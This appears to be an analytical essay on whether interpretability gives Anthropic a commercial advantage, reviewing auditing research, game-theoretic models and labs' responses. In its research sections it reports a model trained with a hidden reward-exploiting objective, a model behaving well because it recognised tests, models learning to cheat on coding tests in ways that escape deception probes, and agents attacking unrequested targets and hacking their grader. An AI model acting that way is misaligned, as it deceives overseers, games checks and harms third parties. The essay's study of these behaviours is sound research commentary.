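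Customers also seem to respond quickly to model quality. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered slow by its standards. He attributed this mainly to users disliking several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, along with customers' concerns about data retention in Claude Fable. This is one commentator's view, and others blamed the season. But if a few disappointing models can slow sales this visibly, any advantage from interpretability is probably small by comparison. Interpretability could still contribute indirectly by helping Anthropic find faults before release and improve its models.

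### How well the tools find hidden faults

That indirect benefit depends on interpretability finding faults that other tests would miss. Amodei's evidence was the exercise with red and blue teams described by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a secret objective, which was to do whatever reward models (the programs that score answers during training) supposedly rated highly. They first trained it on invented documents that described odd biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit the others as well.

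Four teams who knew nothing about this investigated the model for three days. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to make the model reveal its aim.

A critic of the essay objected on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that interpretability had shown no obvious advantage in this exercise. The design supports the objection, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, which contained the documents describing the reward models' preferences. To isolate interpretability's contribution, the organisers would have needed two groups with the same access to everything except the interpretability tools.

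Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in *AuditBench* (2026). They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that direct questioning did not reveal, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs, especially those that had another model write a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that performed well in standalone tests did not help the agent. The agent may have used them badly, so a skilled person might get more out of them.

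Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found that features representing the idea that a situation was an artificial test had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggested that it had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests. This is hard to measure from a model's outputs alone, because they don't always show whether it has recognised a test.

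Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that people should not expect high reliability from interpretability. Current tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and researchers' labels for the rest are approximate. The hardest task is showing that something is absent. Failing to find a feature for deception could mean that the model is honest, that the tool missed the feature, or that deception takes a form nobody thought of. Nanda thought the work was still worth doing because behavioural tests also have serious weaknesses. If a behavioural test misses 20% of faults and an internal check misses 30%, using both would miss 6%, provided they fail independently.

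Sayash Kapoor told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making models behave safely. He regards it as one of several tools, along with filters, verifiers and careful design of the systems around a model, and noted that filtering a model's answers does not require examining its internals. On this view, a customer who wants safety would compare whole systems and might choose a company with mediocre interpretability and excellent filters.

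All of this makes Anthropic's goal for 2027, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems", look distant. There is no public evidence that the company has reached it. Success would also be difficult to demonstrate, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems to check the detected ones against. Researchers plant faults to create such a list, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

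### Whether to train on the test

Goodfire's work on hallucinations conflicts with Amodei's advice to keep interpretability as an independent test of a model. A model trained to score well on a probe might become more honest, or it might only stop producing the pattern the probe detects, and the probe could no longer be used to tell which had happened.

In his footnote, Amodei also warns about a slower version of the problem, in which developers repeatedly use the test to decide how to change the training. Suppose a check catches a fault 90% of the time, and each time it does, the developers retrain the model without removing the fault. If the rounds are independent, the faulty model has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing at least one of ten checks.

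Goodfire argues for using interpretability to guide training, which it calls intentional design. In its view, developers currently work by "guess-and-check", and information from inside the model would give them closer control. As a precaution in the hallucination work, it ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the text written by the model in training. The model in training could influence the copy's internal activity only through that text, so changing its own internal activity would not by itself affect the probes' readings. It could still learn to write false claims that the probes failed to recognise.

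*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) tested how serious such risks are. The researchers gave models coding tasks on which they tend to cheat by writing programs designed only to pass the tests, and penalised them whenever a probe detected deception. Some models learned to cheat in ways the probe did not flag, for instance by justifying the cheating. But models became honest when the penalty was large enough and the researchers also kept them from drifting too far from their original behaviour.

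The risk therefore depends on what a developer trains for and whether it has another way to check the result. People can compare a model's factual claims with reference works, so a developer that trains against a hallucination probe can still check whether the model became more accurate. Deception is harder to check from the outside, and a developer that made its internal test for deception unreliable by training against it might have nothing as good to replace it.

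## How the claim was meant to move others, and what they did

Amodei's challenge to other AI companies relies on competition for customers. If Anthropic won customers by explaining its models, rivals that lost business would fund interpretability research to win it back. The public would then get safer AI, even if the rivals only wanted to protect their sales.

This is one version of what he calls the race to the top, a strategy in which one company's good practice pushes competitors to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that "sometimes" customers or the media have a similar effect. So his best evidence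 is about recruiting, although the 2025 claim was about customers.

Even the recruiting evidence may be misleading. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance. But the strategy only requires a rival to believe that it is losing people or customers.

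On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Amodei said that the spread of interpretability teams to other companies "takes away our competitive advantage", so Anthropic would have to invent something else that others weren't doing.

### An illustrative example with two labs

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to invest in interpretability. In this invented example, the research costs 2 units, and a lab that invests alone takes 5 units of business from the other. If both invest, neither takes any business.

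| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | A −2, B −2 | A +3, B −5 |
| A does not invest | A −5, B +3 | A 0, B 0 |

If B does not invest, A makes 3 by investing and nothing by holding back. If B does invest, A loses 2 by investing and 5 by holding back. A should invest whatever B does, and B should do the same, but each then ends up 2 worse off than if neither had invested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. So a competitor might resent Amodei's dare and still take it up.

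The threat is weaker if competitors can get the benefits of the research for free. Let leakage, *L*, be the share of the advantage that they can copy without paying for the research. A sole investor then takes only 5(1 − *L*) from its rival, so investing pays only if

$$5(1-L) > 2$$

The condition is the same when the rival invests, because holding back then costs 5(1 − *L*) and investing costs 2. A sole investor takes 3 and makes a profit of 1 with 40% leakage, but takes only 1 and loses 1 with 80% leakage. The threat fails once leakage reaches 60%, because investing no longer brings a net gain.

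Anthropic has deliberately increased leakage by publishing its research and giving away its circuit-tracing software. But competitors still need skilled people to make the methods work on their own models, and Anthropic could keep any product built on the research to itself. Nobody knows whether leakage is above or below the threshold, but the more Anthropic shares, the less competitors lose by leaving the research to it.

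In the example, high leakage would also stop a lab that cared only about profit from investing. Anthropic paid for interpretability for years while it had no commercial value, so the company clearly had other motives. Even without leakage, the threat would fail if customers cared so little about explanations that a sole investor took less than 2 from its rival.

Interpretability might instead open a new market, such as lending decisions that no lab's model can lawfully make today. Suppose this market is worth 6 and the research costs each investing lab 2. A lab that invests alone makes 4. If both invest, they split the market equally and make 1 each. A lab that stays out neither gains nor loses. Investing is still each lab's best choice, whatever the other does, and now both can gain without taking each other's customers.

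Leakage has a different effect in this market. Suppose a lab that does no research can capture 3*L* of the 6, or half the market if everything leaks. A sole investor would make 4 − 3*L*, a profit even at 100% leakage. But once one lab has invested, the other can make 3*L* by copying or 1 by investing, so it will invest only if leakage is below a third. Anthropic could therefore have a sound commercial reason to study interpretability and publish everything, while its rivals have no reason to do more than copy.

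### What other labs did

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted over the past year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to pragmatic interpretability. The team would choose problems where its skills gave it an advantage and whose solutions directly helped advanced AI go well, and it would measure progress by empirical results. The shift doesn't look like a response to Amodei, because the team had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders a month before his essay. It also doesn't show whether Google was spending more or less on interpretability. The change probably made the work more useful to Google's products but took it further from the full account of a model's workings that Amodei hoped for.

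Anthropic's own team has since made a similar change, which Jack Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned thinking they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning could miss more. Finding out why a model misbehaved requires explaining particular actions, as a lender would need to do, but the explanation is for the developer and follows an incident.

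OpenAI had studied interpretability before the essay and continued afterwards. In November 2025 its researchers described small language models trained with most of their connections set to zero, which made the circuits easier to isolate. News of its talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership came a year later. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

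OpenAI is willing to spend billions on interpretability, which sounds like what Amodei wanted from a rival, but its motive seems more likely to be its security breaches than fear of losing bank customers to Claude. Anthropic may have had more influence as an investor in Goodfire.

Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly that Amodei's commercial threat led it to invest in interpretability. The threat may have come up in private budget meetings, but the public record shows only what happened after the essay, not why. *Two Anthropics*, a May 2026 commentary, raises the same problem about safety policies. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies resemble Anthropic's, but large labs facing similar regulatory pressure may have arrived at similar rules independently. The commentary concludes that the race to the top is "harder to falsify than it looks".

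### What academics and governments did

In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei complained of "substantial cultural resistance" to mechanistic interpretability in academia. He was concerned by reports that a major machine-learning conference had rejected a popular workshop on the subject for reasons that seemed pretextual.

Some academic work since then has tested the field's foundations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for chance results. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can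 likewise give plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating its uncertainty. Explanations sold to banks would need to pass such tests, so this research could help Amodei's commercial plan even though it casts doubt on existing methods.

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Reify This*, arguing that interpretability researchers mistake abstractions and statistical artefacts for real things inside a model. They wrote a month after Pope Leo XIV called for more interpretability research in an encyclical on AI. Interest in the subject had spread well beyond the labs, though there is no reason to credit Amodei's remark about commercial advantage for that.

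The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, led by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The plan came out three months after Amodei's essay, which had not asked for research funding. The Federation of American Scientists used his MRI comparison, which suggests that the essay at least influenced how others argued for government help.

Anthropic's influence is easier to trace in California, which adopted SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. This is close to the disclosure rule in Amodei's essay, although the law doesn't require anyone to use interpretability. Anthropic had suggested such a rule to the state's AI task force before he published the essay. He later said that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53 and argued for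 a stronger version. Anthropic had this influence through lobbying, without threatening to take a competitor's customers.

### Whether a commercial advantage would make AI safer

Even if rivals responded by investing in interpretability, AI might not become safer. Critics of the essay worry that interpretability also helps companies build more capable models, because engineers can use it like a debugging tool to find out why a model fails and improve it. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, but progress in interpretability could speed up both.

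Supporters can answer that interpretability has so far added little to capabilities compared with direct work on training and computing power. This answer is reassuring about safety but awkward for the commercial claim, because some of the best commercial results, such as Goodfire's reduction in false statements, are improvements to the model itself. Using interpretability to explain a refused mortgage would add much less to a model's abilities. The objection is therefore more serious if the products that sell are those that improve models rather than those that explain decisions.

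A commercial advantage could also intensify competition between labs. Extra customers would give Anthropic more money for its next model, and rivals would have to match that model as well as the interpretability. Amodei thinks the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, because it has more influence over the others, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, pressed Amodei on this in October 2026. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Calvin's complaints included $500 billion in deals for computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei regarded the deals as ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary flexibility, but he conceded the company could have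 handled some of the other matters better. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filtering of biological requests and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

These choices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue, although Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced several of them. Interpretability does not appear in his summary of Amodei's list. The list also does not show whether Anthropic's success has made the industry safer overall, which depends in part on how much that success sped up its competitors.

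Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to run its race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. He considers Anthropic's idea of "the top" far too low to justify this. Amodei finds the trade-off more attractive because he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. But Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case for staying ahead, and therefore the safety case for seeking a commercial advantage.

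Rivals may also copy only what makes a company look responsible. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published a plan in which Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like that of its employees, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this as a voluntary step with credible partners, but concluded that it fell short of what Altman had promised. Even a partial copy can be an improvement, and outsiders could compare OpenAI's agreements with its promise.

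Outsiders would find it harder to judge an interpretability team, because they can count its papers but usually can't tell whether its findings have ever delayed a release. The disclosure rule Amodei proposed in 2025 would help. Without a rule like it, a rival could respond to his challenge by hiring a few researchers and publishing attractive pictures of features.

### Why Amodei came to favour slowing down

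In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies could slow down to deal with risks, even within democratic countries. In a footnote to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compared fighting the market to stopping "a freight train with your toe". He wrote that compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence.

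By June 2026, Amodei was worried about how slowly governments moved. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He was alarmed by the agents' behaviour in a real incident rather than by the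 interpretability finding he had expected in 2025.

The September plan has three steps. AI companies admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, in the spirit of the race to the top. But common limits require an agreement among competitors, which risks breaking antitrust law. Nicholas Felstead had warned of this problem in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) and again in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei wanted the US government to grant a narrow waiver. Ball also lists interpretability among the four areas of work that Amodei thought would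 benefit from the extra time.

Amodei's position had only partly reversed. The 2025 essay already proposed that democracies use part of a lead over China to work on interpretability, and in 2026 he still rejected a complete pause. But his view of competition among companies at home had changed. In 2025 he hoped that competition would help interpretability catch up with AI, and by September 2026 he also wanted companies to agree to slow AI down.

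Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, agreed that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning. On this view, a race to the top run by the leading company can't replace outside rules.

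In November Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, and the overall pace of development. In 2025 he had asked for light-touch disclosure. He still relies on market incentives too, and the same essay calls the race to the top a "powerful way" to counteract commercial pressure to cut corners. But he no longer presents interpretability as the commercial advantage that will draw companies into that race.
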